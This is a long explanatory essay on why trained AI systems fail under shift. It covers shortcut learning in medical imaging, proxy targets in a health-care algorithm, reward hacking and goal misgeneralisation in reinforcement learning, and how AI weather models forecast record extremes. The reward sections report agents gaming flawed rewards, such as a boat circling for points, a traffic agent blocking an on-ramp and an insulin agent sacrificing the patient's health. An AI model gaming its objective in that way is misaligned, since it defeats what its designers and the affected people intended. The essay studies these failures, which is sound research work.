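Later results are mixed. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports that Kömen and colleagues evaluated 20 such models and found none fully robust, though those trained on more data tended to do better. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) found that three benchmarks ranked 20 models in nearly the same order of robustness, so a hospital can use such rankings when it chooses a model. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* had more favourable results. It varied the stains and scanners for a rare group of tumours, and several models performed fairly well, especially when training included a few slides with different stains.

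In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2026) built an image editor that adds a chosen disease to a real chest X-ray and keeps the rest of the patient's anatomy. They tested four current models by adding a disease to disease-free X-rays and checking whether the models' estimates for other diseases also rose. This happened in all four. In Ark+, the less affected of the two foundation models, adding a lung mass raised the estimates for the other diseases by 20 to 58 percentile points. The models may have learned that patients with one serious finding often have others.

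Part of this effect comes from the image editor. For most of the diseases, radiologists saw an enlarged heart in 35% to 50% of the edited images, though nobody had asked for one. A model that reports an enlarged heart in those images is correct. But the enlarged hearts cannot easily explain why the estimate for a hernia also rises. Researchers know less about which parts of a network produce such behaviour, and *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) describes the mechanism in medical imaging as not yet established.

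### Giving the rare cases more weight

In the scanner example, the mark is misleading in 5% of the training images. If the hospital gives each of those images 19 times as much weight as the others, the mark agrees with the diagnosis in only half of the weighted data and becomes useless. The model then has to use the shadow, and its score at the home hospital falls from 95% to 80%, the same as its score at the other hospital. A team that compared models only by their held-out scores would reject the repaired model.

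In 2019 Sagawa, Koh and colleagues showed that giving more weight to the worst-performing group does little when a large network can fit every training image perfectly, because no loss remains to reweight. When they also limited how closely the network could fit the training data, accuracy on the worst group rose by 10 to 40 percentage points. Kumar's results on Waterbirds show that some of this benefit is possible without group labels.

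Correcting a network's reliance on a shortcut may not require retraining the whole network. In 2022 Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson found that networks that relied on the background in Waterbirds had often also learned useful features of the bird. They left the learned features unchanged and retrained only the last layer, which combines them into an answer, on a small set with equal numbers from each group. Worst-group accuracy rose from about 75% to about 93%. In the scanner example, this would mean keeping the detectors for the mark and the shadow but setting the mark's weight to zero. The method needs examples in which the shortcut fails, and collecting them requires knowing what the shortcut is.

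Another approach is to remove information about the hospital. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* describes a correction to a pathology model that lowered the AUC for identifying the hospital from 0.948 to 0.579, close to guessing, while the AUC for the disease fell only from 0.982 to 0.961. But some hospitals may have sicker patients than others, so the correction can also remove real medical information. The correction also cannot work on data like DeGrave and colleagues' first COVID-19 dataset, where the source and the diagnosis matched perfectly, because removing one would remove the other.

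Cooke and colleagues also used their edited X-rays for training. Compared with a model trained only on the same real images, AUC rose by 3% to 19% in internal tests, and by 1% to 11% in external tests for five of six diseases. However, each edited image had only one added disease. This introduced a weaker shortcut in the opposite direction, so the new model tended to underestimate a second disease when one was already present.

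### Training across several hospitals

Developers with data from several hospitals can look for features that predict the diagnosis equally well at all of them. Suppose the mark agrees with the diagnosis 95% of the time at one hospital and 60% at another, while the shadow agrees 80% of the time at both. Some methods penalise a system for relying on features whose agreement with the diagnosis varies between hospitals, which should lead it to favour the shadow.

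*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) tested many methods meant to help models work on data from new sources. The researchers used seven image collections, each drawn from several sources, and measured accuracy on a source left out of training. Plain training on the combined data did about as well as the specialized methods when they tuned it with equal care. They also stressed that every method has settings to choose, and that developers cannot choose them using results on data they don't have, such as data from a new hospital.

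The scanner example shows how plain training can do so well. With equal amounts of data from the two hospitals, the mark agrees with the diagnosis 77.5% of the time overall, compared with 80% for the shadow. If the model cannot tell the hospitals apart, the best rule for the combined data is to follow the shadow whenever the two disagree. But if it can recognise the hospital, as the pneumonia networks could, it may still do better on those data by following the mark at the first hospital.

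Zech and colleagues' results fit both parts of this account. Their network trained on two sources used the difference between them, but it also had the highest AUC on the Indiana data, at 0.815, compared with 0.725 and 0.756 for the networks trained on one source. The Indiana data had so few pneumonia cases that chance could explain the improvement.

Later work has looked more at the data used in a model's initial training. *Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification* argues that foundation models should perform better on data from new laboratories because their training already included data from many, and examines how much a special training method still adds. It treats foundation models and the training method as complementary, since performance still varies between sites. Kömen and colleagues' results support this view, because a drop in performance between centres remained even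 after standardising the slides' colours and correcting the models' representations.

### People take shortcuts too

The Allen School (2021), the University of Washington department behind the COVID-19 study, wrote that AI models, like humans, tend to look for shortcuts. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that seemed to navigate a maze by subtle differences in colour, which rats see poorly, but were in fact smelling the paint. Similarly, students who memorise a chapter can outscore students who understand it if the exam tests only facts. One might therefore argue that shortcuts are an ordinary result of learning, and that calling them "shortcuts" expresses our disappointment more than it identifies an error.

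The objection is right that the model did not fail to learn. At the model's home hospital, following the mark is at least as accurate as any other way of using the mark and the shadow. Geirhos and colleagues say that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder", and describe these failures as generalisation in a direction people did not intend. Calling them failures to learn would suggest that more training on the same data should help, but in the scanner example it would not.

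But the designers' intention still matters to anyone who uses the system. Zech and colleagues describe a hypothetical model meant to detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. Doctors often treat the condition by inserting a tube into the chest, and the tube is easier to see on an X-ray than the collapse. A model that detects tubes could score well at every hospital that treats patients this way, so testing it at new hospitals might not reveal that it relies on them. In an emergency department, it could miss the patients who have not yet received a tube and most need the diagnosis.

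## What happens when the training target is not quite the task?

In the X-ray examples, the training labels recorded roughly what people wanted to know, but the models relied on the wrong evidence to predict it. Sometimes the target itself is wrong. Developers often cannot measure what they want, such as how much care a patient needs, so they train the system on a proxy target, something measurable that usually correlates with it. A system can become very good at the proxy target while doing the intended task badly.

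A system can also learn the wrong aim from a correct target. If two aims lead to the same actions throughout training, both earn the same score, and the system may learn the unintended one. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation.

### Predicting cost instead of need

American health systems run programmes that give extra nursing and appointments to patients with complex needs. Places are expensive, so hospitals use algorithms to choose patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one of the most widely used of these algorithms, using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one hospital. The hospital automatically put forward patients whom the algorithm scored above the 97th percentile of risk, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

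The algorithm used a year of insurance records, without the patient's race, to predict the patient's total medical costs in the following year. It predicted costs well for both Black and white patients, but its scores understated Black patients' need for care relative to white patients'. Among the top 5% of scores, Black patients had average costs of $35,541 and white patients $34,059. At the 97th percentile, however, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic illnesses on average and white patients 3.8. Among patients with the same number of illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year. The likely reasons include difficulty in reaching care and a poorer relationship with doctors.

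The researchers simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier white patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients being swapped were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients among those automatically put forward from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They also trained three new models in the same way on the same kind of data, changing only the target. The table describes the patients that each model placed in its top 3%:

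| Training target | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic illnesses | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model was reasonably good at finding the patients the other two were trained to find. A developer could have defended any of the three targets, but the share of Black patients in the group was nearly twice as high with one target as with another.

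### A boat that never finished the race

In reinforcement learning, a system called an agent takes actions, receives a number called a reward, and learns by trial and error to collect more of it. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the route. The researchers had assumed the score would reflect finishing the race. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but its average score was 20% higher than that of human players.

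DeepMind (2020) describes the points as a shaping reward, given for steps towards a goal to make the goal easier to learn. Such rewards can change which behaviour scores highest, as they did here.

### Why more training can make the result worse

A small calculation with invented numbers shows how a proxy can help at first and then do harm. A boat has 15 minutes. Each minute of racing earns 1 point, from targets along the course, and each minute of circling earns 2. People care only about the minutes spent racing. An untrained agent wastes all its time, and training changes its behaviour in whatever direction raises the score fastest:

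| Stage of training | Minutes racing (true value) | Minutes circling | Minutes wasted | Score (proxy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 15 | 0 |
| Early | 3 | 6 | 6 | 15 |
| No time left to waste | 5 | 10 | 0 | 25 |
| Later | 2 | 13 | 0 | 28 |
| Fully trained | 0 | 15 | 0 | 30 |

At first, the agent races more and circles more by wasting less time. Once it has no wasted time left, it can gain points only by replacing racing with circling. While gaining the last 5 points, it loses all the progress it made while gaining the first 25. A team could stop training at 25 points, but only if it measured something besides the score.

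This is a case of Goodhart's law, which is popularly taken to mean that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives the same explanation in general form. An agent's possible behaviours form a many-sided shape, and training moves through it in the direction of the proxy until it reaches a boundary. Moving along the boundary can still raise the proxy while lowering the true reward. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 experiments in small artificial environments. The proxies were blends of the true reward and a random one, so the figure is weak evidence of how often rewards written by people fail.

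Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, calculate how much improvement a proxy can guarantee. Suppose the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of r in the situations that an existing way of acting leads to. A new agent raises the proxy by g standard deviations, and χ² measures how far the situations it meets differ from the familiar ones. If it meets no situation that the old way never reached, the true reward improves by at least

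r × g − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − g²)

standard deviations. With r = 0.8, g = 1 and χ² = 1.25, that is 0.5. If further training doubles g to 2 but raises χ² to 13, it is −0.2, so the agent might now be worse than what it replaced. Liu and colleagues trained agents to do well under the worst true reward that fits the correlation. In five environments, this gave better worst-case results than an earlier method that only penalised unfamiliar behaviour.

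### Recent attempts to repair a reward

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, worked with four simulated single-task agents whose rewards were known to be faulty:

| Task | Fault in the reward | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| Give insulin to a diabetic patient | Puts the cost of treatment first | Sacrificed the patient's health to save money |
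| Control a group of driverless cars on a motorway | Counts average speed | Blocked the on-ramp so that other cars could not join |
| Set pandemic restrictions | Leaves out the political cost of lockdowns | Kept strict rules when infections were low |
| Water tomatoes on a grid | Counts tomatoes that look watered, as all do from the sprinkler | Never watered all the tomatoes |

Their method compares the agent's behaviour with that of a reference policy, which does the same task but need not do it well. It learns a correction to the reward from judgements about which behaviour is better, mainly lowering the reward for actions that had been rewarded too highly. Agents trained on the corrected reward did better than the reference in all four tasks. But the judgements came from a program that had the true reward, so the experiment did not test whether people would judge as well. In the insulin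 task, training for much longer on the corrected reward eventually made the patient's results worse again.

### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a simple video game, introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), in which a character starts at the far left of a level and must get past obstacles to a coin at the far right. The coin is the only source of reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps, always with the coin against the wall at the right-hand end. The agents learned to reach it reliably. When the researchers then put the coin in random places that the agent could reach, the agents still avoided the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

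An agent can also hit a coin by accident, so success rates need a baseline. In a follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The small difference could come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

Langosco and colleagues then varied the coin's position during training. When just 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, agents missed the coin and ran to the end much less often, and raising that percentage reduced the failures further. A little variety helped less in a similar maze game, where a mouse had to find cheese. Agents trained with the cheese in the top right corner went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. Varying the cheese's position within a larger area around the corner during training improved the results, but agents kept using location as a guide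 until the area was quite large.

"Run to the end" is a guess at what the agents had learned, so the researchers tested it on levels with an end wall that the character could pass through. The agent reached the wall 114 times and kept going right, through it, every time. But the part of its network that estimates future reward gave the highest value to standing just before the wall, so one training run had produced two different wrong aims, neither involving the coin.

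Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, show that the length of training episodes can have the same effect. Their agent earned a point for each apple and lost one if a monster caught it. Shields earned no points but protected it from monsters. They trained it on episodes of 25 steps, when monsters were nearly always present, so collecting shields was sensible. In episodes of 200 steps, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields instead of apples. Agents trained on episodes of 100 steps did not have this problem.

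Such an agent can do worse than a broken one because it keeps its skills. Another agent in the same paper learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When the researchers turned its view upside down, it got stuck and lost few points. When they replaced the expert with a partner that took the wrong order, it followed the partner skilfully and kept losing points.

### Telling the two faults apart

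The boat and the coin agent both had high training scores. Langosco and colleagues point out that the boat still earns a high score when it circles in the lagoon, because the score itself is flawed, while the coin agent earns nothing when it runs past the coin, because its reward was correct.

Fixing the boat's behavior requires a different reward. Training it on more courses would not help if circling still gave the highest reward, just as more insurance records would only have improved the health algorithm's predictions of cost. The coin agent's reward can stay the same, but its training has to include levels where reaching the coin and reaching the end require different actions. The coin agent learned a shortcut, as the X-ray model did with the scanner mark, but its shortcut is a goal it pursues rather than a clue it uses to make a prediction.

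Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, use a calculation to show why a few such levels may not be enough. Suppose the total reward in a level is between 0 and 1, and the two aims conflict in 1% of training levels. An agent that perfectly follows the wrong aim then loses at most 0.01 reward on average, so training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible score can produce that agent. In their experiments, ordinary training produced the wrong aim until about 10% of levels separated the aims in two maze games, and about 1% in a third, so the 2% that was enough in CoinRun is not a general rule.

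They also tried methods that train more often on levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible result. In the game where the cheese was usually in the corner, these methods worked when 1% of levels put it elsewhere. The methods can fail when nobody knows the best possible result. In a game about keys and chests, one method that estimated it from the agent's own past scores did worse than ordinary training. The approach also needs the reward to be correct in the rare levels, so it would not have fixed the boat's behavior.

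Predicting which aim an agent will learn is harder. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89% of the time, so colour mattered more than shape. Using different objects and mazes, Brown and Young (2026) found in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* that shape usually mattered more. They trained 108 agents, some to reach one object and others to reach one object and then, in a second stage of training, another. They tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects. The agents' choices were fairly consistent. When each object was given a single score for each agent, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often in 89.7% of the pairs not used to fit them. Aims from the first stage often persisted after the second, so an agent's latest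 task is not enough to predict its choices. The researchers also built a model that predicts these preferences from an agent's training history, though so far only for small mazes.

### Are wrong targets easy to spot and fix?

One could argue that a mismatch between target and task is not very serious in a narrow system, because the system has one job and people can see when it is doing the wrong one and change the target. The boat example supports this view, since anyone watching could see the problem, and OpenAI suggested that a very small amount of human feedback might have prevented it.

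The health algorithm's bias was easy to fix but hard to detect. After Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer, it repeated their analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. Replacing cost as the training target with an index of cost and health, while keeping the data and training process, cut the measured bias by 84%. The usual checks had not revealed the bias. An industry comparison of ten widely used algorithms, including this one, judged them by how well they predicted cost. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that a conventional test of validity would have approved cost as a measure. Review by doctors also corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, compared with 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores.

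No single patient's score looked wrong, and the researchers found the pattern only by linking scores to medical records and comparing groups. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a test that can flag such a target before anyone deploys a model. The test showed a clear difference between high-risk Black and white patients when the target was total cost, and no significant difference when it was chronic illness. But a team still has to think of the right groups to compare and have a better target available. Even a count of illnesses is a proxy, since a patient who rarely sees a doctor may have unrecorded illnesses.

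Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that correcting rewards by hand is slow even for a single task, because a designer has to train an agent, watch it, edit the reward and train again.

The reply works least well for the coin agent, because its target needed no correction and its behaviour in training was exactly what people wanted. Moving some coins is easy, but only someone who already suspects that position matters would think to do it. Reading the agent's rules could reveal the problem earlier. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) trained a readable decision tree as an agent on a small grid where the goal was always in the top right corner. The tree solved the grid, and a reader could see that it had not learned to look for the goal. The CoinRun agents were neural networks that worked from pixels, and nobody could read their rules this way.

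## Can trained systems handle events more extreme than those they learned from?

Researchers can test whether a game-playing agent relies on a coin's position by moving the coin, but they can't create a record-breaking hurricane to test a weather model. They can instead wait for a record-breaking event, or remove the strongest past storms from the training data and test the model on them. They have done both with trained weather models, which can be compared directly with programs built on physical equations.

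### Two ways to forecast the weather

A physics-based model divides the atmosphere into a three-dimensional grid. It starts from an analysis, which is an estimate of the current temperature, pressure, wind and humidity in every cell. It then uses equations for the movement of air, heat and moisture to calculate the state a few minutes later, and repeats this until it reaches the day of the forecast. People wrote the equations, along with approximate rules for things smaller than a cell, such as individual clouds. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts has the leading model, which it has run once at high resolution, a forecast known as HRES, and 50 more times from slightly different starting states. A group of forecasts like this, called an ensemble, shows the range of possible weather.

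A trained weather model contains no such equations. It usually learns from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that the European Centre made by fitting a physics-based model to historical observations. Each training example pairs the state of the atmosphere at one time with its state 6 or 12 hours later, which the network learns to predict. For a longer forecast, the network takes its own output as the next input. WeatherNext 2, a Google DeepMind model, produces about 87 million numbers at each 6-hour step. Alet, Price and colleagues (2025) report in *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* that it completes a 15-day forecast in under a minute on one chip.

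Equations should have an advantage in extreme conditions because they apply to storms of any strength. In a tropical cyclone, for example, the inward force from the difference in pressure roughly balances two outward effects of the wind:

pressure force = V²/r + fV

where V is the wind speed, r is the distance from the centre, and f depends on latitude. At 50 km from the centre in the tropics, doubling the wind from 30 to 60 metres a second requires nearly four times the pressure force. This balance follows from a physics-based model's equations of motion, even for a storm stronger than any in history. A trained model has to pick up the relationship from the storms in its data. It could learn a rule that fits those storms and fails on stronger ones, as Wen and colleagues' small network learned a curve that was right between 0 and 1 and wrong beyond. The laws of physics stay the same for a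 stronger storm, so this is a case of covariate shift.

### Training without strong storms

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, tested this on FourCastNet, a trained weather model. A "gray swan" is an event that is physically possible but so rare that the training data contain no example. They turned strong storms into artificial gray swans by removing them from the 1979–2015 training data. They measured a storm's strength by its lowest sea-level air pressure in hectopascals (hPa), where lower means stronger. In the ERA5 weather dataset, a pressure below 988 hPa in the tropics corresponds roughly to Category 3 or above on the usual five-point scale, and one below 970 hPa to Category 5.

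They made five training sets and trained five networks on each, with different random starting weights, which gave 25 networks in total:

| Training set | What the researchers removed | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Nothing | Fairly good, but somewhat too weak |
| Random | A random quarter of the data, keeping all strong tropical storms | About the same as Full |
| No strong storms | All times with a tropical storm below 988 hPa anywhere | Far too weak, barely below 980 hPa |
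| None in the western Pacific | The same, but only for storms in that ocean basin | In that basin, many storms well below 970 hPa |
| None in the North Atlantic | The same, but only for storms in that ocean basin | In that basin, many storms well below 970 hPa |

The test used the 20 Category 5 storms of 2018–2023, each with 51 slightly different starting states. One of them was Hurricane Lee in 2023, whose winds rose by 85 miles an hour in a day. Almost all the forecasts from the Full and Random networks showed Lee reaching Category 5, about a day late. Every forecast from the networks trained without strong storms showed Lee weakening at first, and its pressure stayed above 980 hPa for all five days.

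These networks also did badly when the forecast began with a storm stronger than any tropical storm in their training data. They weakened it towards the range covered by that data while the real storm intensified. A few forecasts reached 970 hPa, but only because the calculation had become unstable and was about to break down. Anyone relying on the forecasts for Lee would have expected a moderate Category 3 storm. Comparing the five networks would not have given a warning, because they all made the same mistake.

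Ordinary tests would not have revealed the problem either, because the networks trained without strong storms were about as accurate as the others on global weather, Category 1 and 2 storms, and the paths of the Category 5 storms. A lack of training data cannot explain the failure, since the Random networks had equally little.

The networks had also trained on many storms outside the tropics with pressures below 988 hPa, but these examples didn't help. Those storms get their energy from temperature contrasts in the atmosphere, while tropical cyclones get theirs from rising warm, moist air. Low pressure outside the tropics also often comes with fairly light winds.

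Training on strong storms helped even when the storms came from another ocean. The networks trained without strong western Pacific storms predicted that all 13 Category 5 storms tested there would intensify, and for 3 of them they did about as well as the Full networks. Sun and colleagues found this surprising because the inputs include location information, which a network could have used to treat each ocean separately. These networks may have done worse on the other storms because they had fewer intense storms to learn from.

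Forecasts from both the Full networks and those trained without strong storms failed to reproduce the balance between wind and pressure within about 200 km of the storm's centre. The Full networks could still produce strong storms, so the missing balance alone cannot explain why the other networks' storms were so weak.

This result comes from one model and one kind of event. Sun and colleagues expect similar results from other trained weather models because they learn in much the same way, but they did not test any.

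### Real records

In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) used unprecedented events. For each place and calendar month, they took the highest and lowest temperatures and the strongest wind in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017, then looked for cases in 2018 and 2020 that broke these records. In 2020 alone there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. There were far fewer separate events, because neighbouring places often broke records in the same heatwave.

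One study compared HRES with three leading trained models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi. Across all weather in 2020, the trained models had smaller wind errors than HRES at nearly all forecast lengths, but only GraphCast and Fuxi were usually better on temperature. For record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES did better than the trained models at almost every forecast length.

The trained models forecast too few records, and their forecasts were too cool for hot records and too warm for cold ones. Their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the record was broken, as if the forecasts had a soft upper or lower limit in each place. HRES's error on cold records hardly changed with the margin. It underestimated large heat and wind records somewhat, but much less than the trained models did.

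Judging forecasts only on days when a record fell can favour a model that predicts extremes too often. Zhang and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on cases where the forecast was above the old record, and HRES still did better. They also mention that GraphCast, a trained model, predicted the unprecedented rainfall in Dubai in 2024 well, possibly because similar extremes had occurred in other regions. That explanation would fit the results for storms in different oceans.

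### Why squared error leads to an average

In October 2026, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues argued in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* that the training loss made this comparison unfair. The trained models learn by minimising squared error, which leads them to forecast the average of the possible outcomes, while HRES is a single run of a physics-based model and follows just one of them.

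To see why, suppose a model must give one number f for a future temperature Y. Let m be the conditional mean, the average of all possible temperatures given today's weather, weighted by their probabilities. The error can be split into two parts, Y − f = (Y − m) + (m − f). Squaring this and taking the average gives

average of (Y − f)² = average of (Y − m)² + (m − f)²

The cross term, 2(m − f)(Y − m), disappears because the average of Y − m is zero. The forecast doesn't affect the first part, and the second is smallest when f = m. So the best forecast under squared error is the conditional mean.

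For example, suppose there is a 90% chance of 30°C and a 10% chance of 42°C. The conditional mean is 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 42 = 31.2°C. A perfectly trained model would forecast this temperature, which will not occur, and on the hot day it would be 10.8 degrees too low. If the local record were 40°C, the model would never forecast a new record under these conditions, although one would occur in a tenth of such cases. *WP-MIP* (McTaggart-Cowan, Magnusson and colleagues, 2026) describes the same effect on weather maps. Squared error penalises a misplaced storm twice, once where the storm occurs and once where it was forecast, so training teaches a network to smooth out small features that it cannot place.

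A probabilistic model avoids this by producing many possible forecasts. WeatherNext 2 learns by minimising the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS):

average of |x − y| − ½ × average of |x − x′|

where y is what happened, and x and x′ are two forecasts drawn at random from the model. The first term rewards forecasts that are close to the outcome, and the second rewards them for differing from each other. In the example, the average losses are:

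| Forecast | Squared error | CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| Always 30°C | 14.40 | 1.20 |
| Always 31.2°C | 12.96 | 2.16 |
| Always 42°C | 129.60 | 10.80 |
| 30°C in 90% of the model's forecasts, 42°C in 10% | – | 1.08 |

The CRPS is lowest on average when the model's forecasts match the true probabilities, so training to minimize it favors keeping 42°C among the forecasts.

### Probabilistic forecasts of record heat

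Wessel and colleagues compared the European Centre's physics ensemble with two probabilistic trained models, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen. WeatherGen is an operational version of an earlier model, GenCast. The test covered forecasts of temperatures over land in 2022, up to five days ahead. They also tested the physics ensemble with a simple statistical correction based on its errors in 2018 and 2019, because weather services rarely publish raw output.

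The table shows how often a heat record was hotter than every forecast in the ensemble. It also shows the improvement in the Brier score for records three days ahead. This score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability of an event and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't.

| Ensemble | Records above every member | Improvement in Brier score over the raw physics ensemble |
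|---|---|---|
| Physics, raw | 39–45% | – |
| Physics, corrected | 9–16% | 14% |
| WeatherGen | 11–21% | 21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 9–17% | 24% |

Records occurred 48% more often than the raw physics ensemble predicted, while WeatherNext 2's predicted frequency was within about 3% of the actual one. During the heatwave of July 2022, the temperature in London exceeded every physics forecast made 36 hours ahead and every one made 12 hours ahead. The trained models still gave a substantial probability to temperatures near the one observed.

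The corrected physics ensemble missed about as few records as the trained models. This suggests that much of the original difference in misses arose because the physics ensemble's forecasts were too similar to one another and often too cool, which a simple formula can partly correct. But the corrected ensemble predicted records too often, and the trained models still gave better probabilities.

The results also depend on what counts as the true temperature. Wessel and colleagues mainly used the European Centre's operational analysis, which has a finer grid than ERA5. The analysis contained 795,818 heat records in 2022 and ERA5 contained 622,799, but only 317,268 were in both. With ERA5 as the truth, the two trained models no longer led on every measure, and the physics ensemble predicted the probability of a record better at some forecast lengths. The researchers also checked the forecasts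 against thermometers at 5,778 weather stations, where 50–52% of records were above every member of the trained ensembles, compared with 62–63% for the physics ensemble. The station results support the claim that the trained models did better, although all the ensembles missed at least half of the records.

### Does averaging explain the earlier failures?

Averaging cannot explain why Sun and colleagues' networks did so much worse when trained without strong storms. All the networks had the same structure and the same loss, and differed only in their training data and random seeds. If the loss alone had weakened the storms, it would have weakened them equally in every group. The loss may still explain why even the Full networks' storms were slightly too weak.

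Averaging explains only part of what Zhang and colleagues found. A model that forecasts averages will predict too few records, as theirs did. But the temperature example shows that averaging doesn't by itself give a model larger errors than a single physical run on record days. Suppose the run is a random draw from the same probabilities, so it gives 30°C nine times in ten and 42°C once. On days that turn out to be 42°C, the run's average forecast is still 31.2°C, and its root-mean-square error is 11.4 degrees, slightly larger than the 10.8 degrees for a model that always forecasts the average. To do better on those days, the run must contain extra information about the coming weather or be biased towards extremes.

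HRES seems to differ from a random member of the physics ensemble. In the 2022 data, HRES was above the ensemble's average in more than 80% of record cases, whereas a random member of a roughly symmetric ensemble would be above it about half the time. Wessel and colleagues attribute this to HRES being a single run instead of an average, but that alone would not produce such a high share. HRES has a finer grid and starts from the centre's best estimate of the current weather, and either could contribute to the difference.

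The averaging explanation also fits poorly with when the gap between HRES and the trained models is largest. Possible outcomes are close together a day ahead and spread out over the following week, so averaging should do the most harm in longer forecasts, but Zhang and colleagues found the largest gap in short ones. Their scoring may explain part of this, because they mainly judged HRES against the European Centre's own analysis, and McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues warn that this favours the model that produced the analysis. However, HRES also did better when Zhang and colleagues judged operational versions of two trained models against that same analysis.

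However, Wessel and colleagues cite two recent studies in which trained models that give a single forecast contained more information about extremes than their physics-based counterparts, once researchers had statistically corrected the forecasts. If these results hold, some of the apparent failure comes from how people read the output, and a forecaster who knew that a model's forecasts of extremes were too mild could adjust them.

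### Were the 2022 records new to the models?

In the 2022 study, a record is a temperature above the highest value for 1979–2017 at the same place, month and hour. The models' training data continued past 2017, so it may already have included temperatures as high as these records.

Alet and colleagues explain that each year's WeatherGen forecasts came from a version fine-tuned only on data from before that year, so the 2022 forecasts were a fair test on weather the model had not seen. But the fine-tuning data covered 2016 to 2021, so some of the 2022 "records" may have been no hotter than temperatures from 2018 to 2021 in that data.

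WeatherNext 2 is harder to assess. Its developers used data from 2022 to compare designs, then included that year in the final research model's training data. Google says its public forecast archive, which begins in January 2022, came from an operational version derived from that model. In describing the archive, Google doesn't say when the operational version's training data ended. If the data included 2022, the study tested WeatherNext 2 partly on weather it had been trained on. Two versions of a smaller relative are available, but according to Hugging Face's *weathernext2-mini* page, their training data run through 2022 for one and 2023 for the other, so neither can be tested on 2022 as unseen weather. The comparison by McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues uses forecasts for 2024 because the training data of many such models extend through 2022.

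The main result doesn't depend on WeatherNext 2, because WeatherGen also beat the physics ensemble and missed only slightly more records. A version of GenCast trained only on ERA5 provides a stricter test. The released version's training data end in 2018 and the researchers examined forecasts for 2020, so the training data could have included few comparable events. GenCast clearly beat the physics ensemble on heat records when judged against ERA5, but it was the worst model in the comparison when judged against the operational analysis. Each kind of model does better against the data it was built around, so it's hard to tell how much of either result reflects the models' ability to forecast extremes.

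A temperature that sets a record in one place may be common in another. London first reached 40°C in July 2022, but Baghdad often reaches it in summer. If trained models can generalise from similar events in other regions, as FourCastNet did with storms, they could predict local heat records well and still fail on an event stronger than anything in their data. But heatwaves can have different causes in different regions, so having equally high temperatures from elsewhere in the training data may not be enough for a model to predict a local record.

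### Better tracks, weak winds

*Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) tested probabilistic models on tropical cyclones from years outside each model's training period. For 2025, it compared WeatherNext 2 and the operational GenCast with the European Centre's physics ensemble, scoring each ensemble by how densely its forecast positions clustered around the storm's true position. The comparison covered the 41 storms, out of 53, that enough members of every ensemble had predicted. WeatherNext 2 scored better than the physics ensemble for about 90% of these storms, and GenCast did for 78%.

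Trained models were already good at predicting storm tracks, because tracks depend mostly on large-scale winds that are not rare. But in TCBench, another benchmark the researchers cite, an American physics ensemble predicted tracks better than the trained ensembles tested.

The probabilistic models' strongest winds were still too weak, especially in the first days of a forecast, while the physics ensemble's average error stayed within 10%. The training target is a more likely cause than averaging, because neither model learns by minimising squared error in a way that leads to a single average forecast. ERA5 itself underestimates the peak winds of cyclones, and the trained models' winds and pressures were closer to ERA5 than to the operational analysis used to fine-tune them. Chalumeau and colleagues caution that this resemblance does not prove that ERA5 caused the error.

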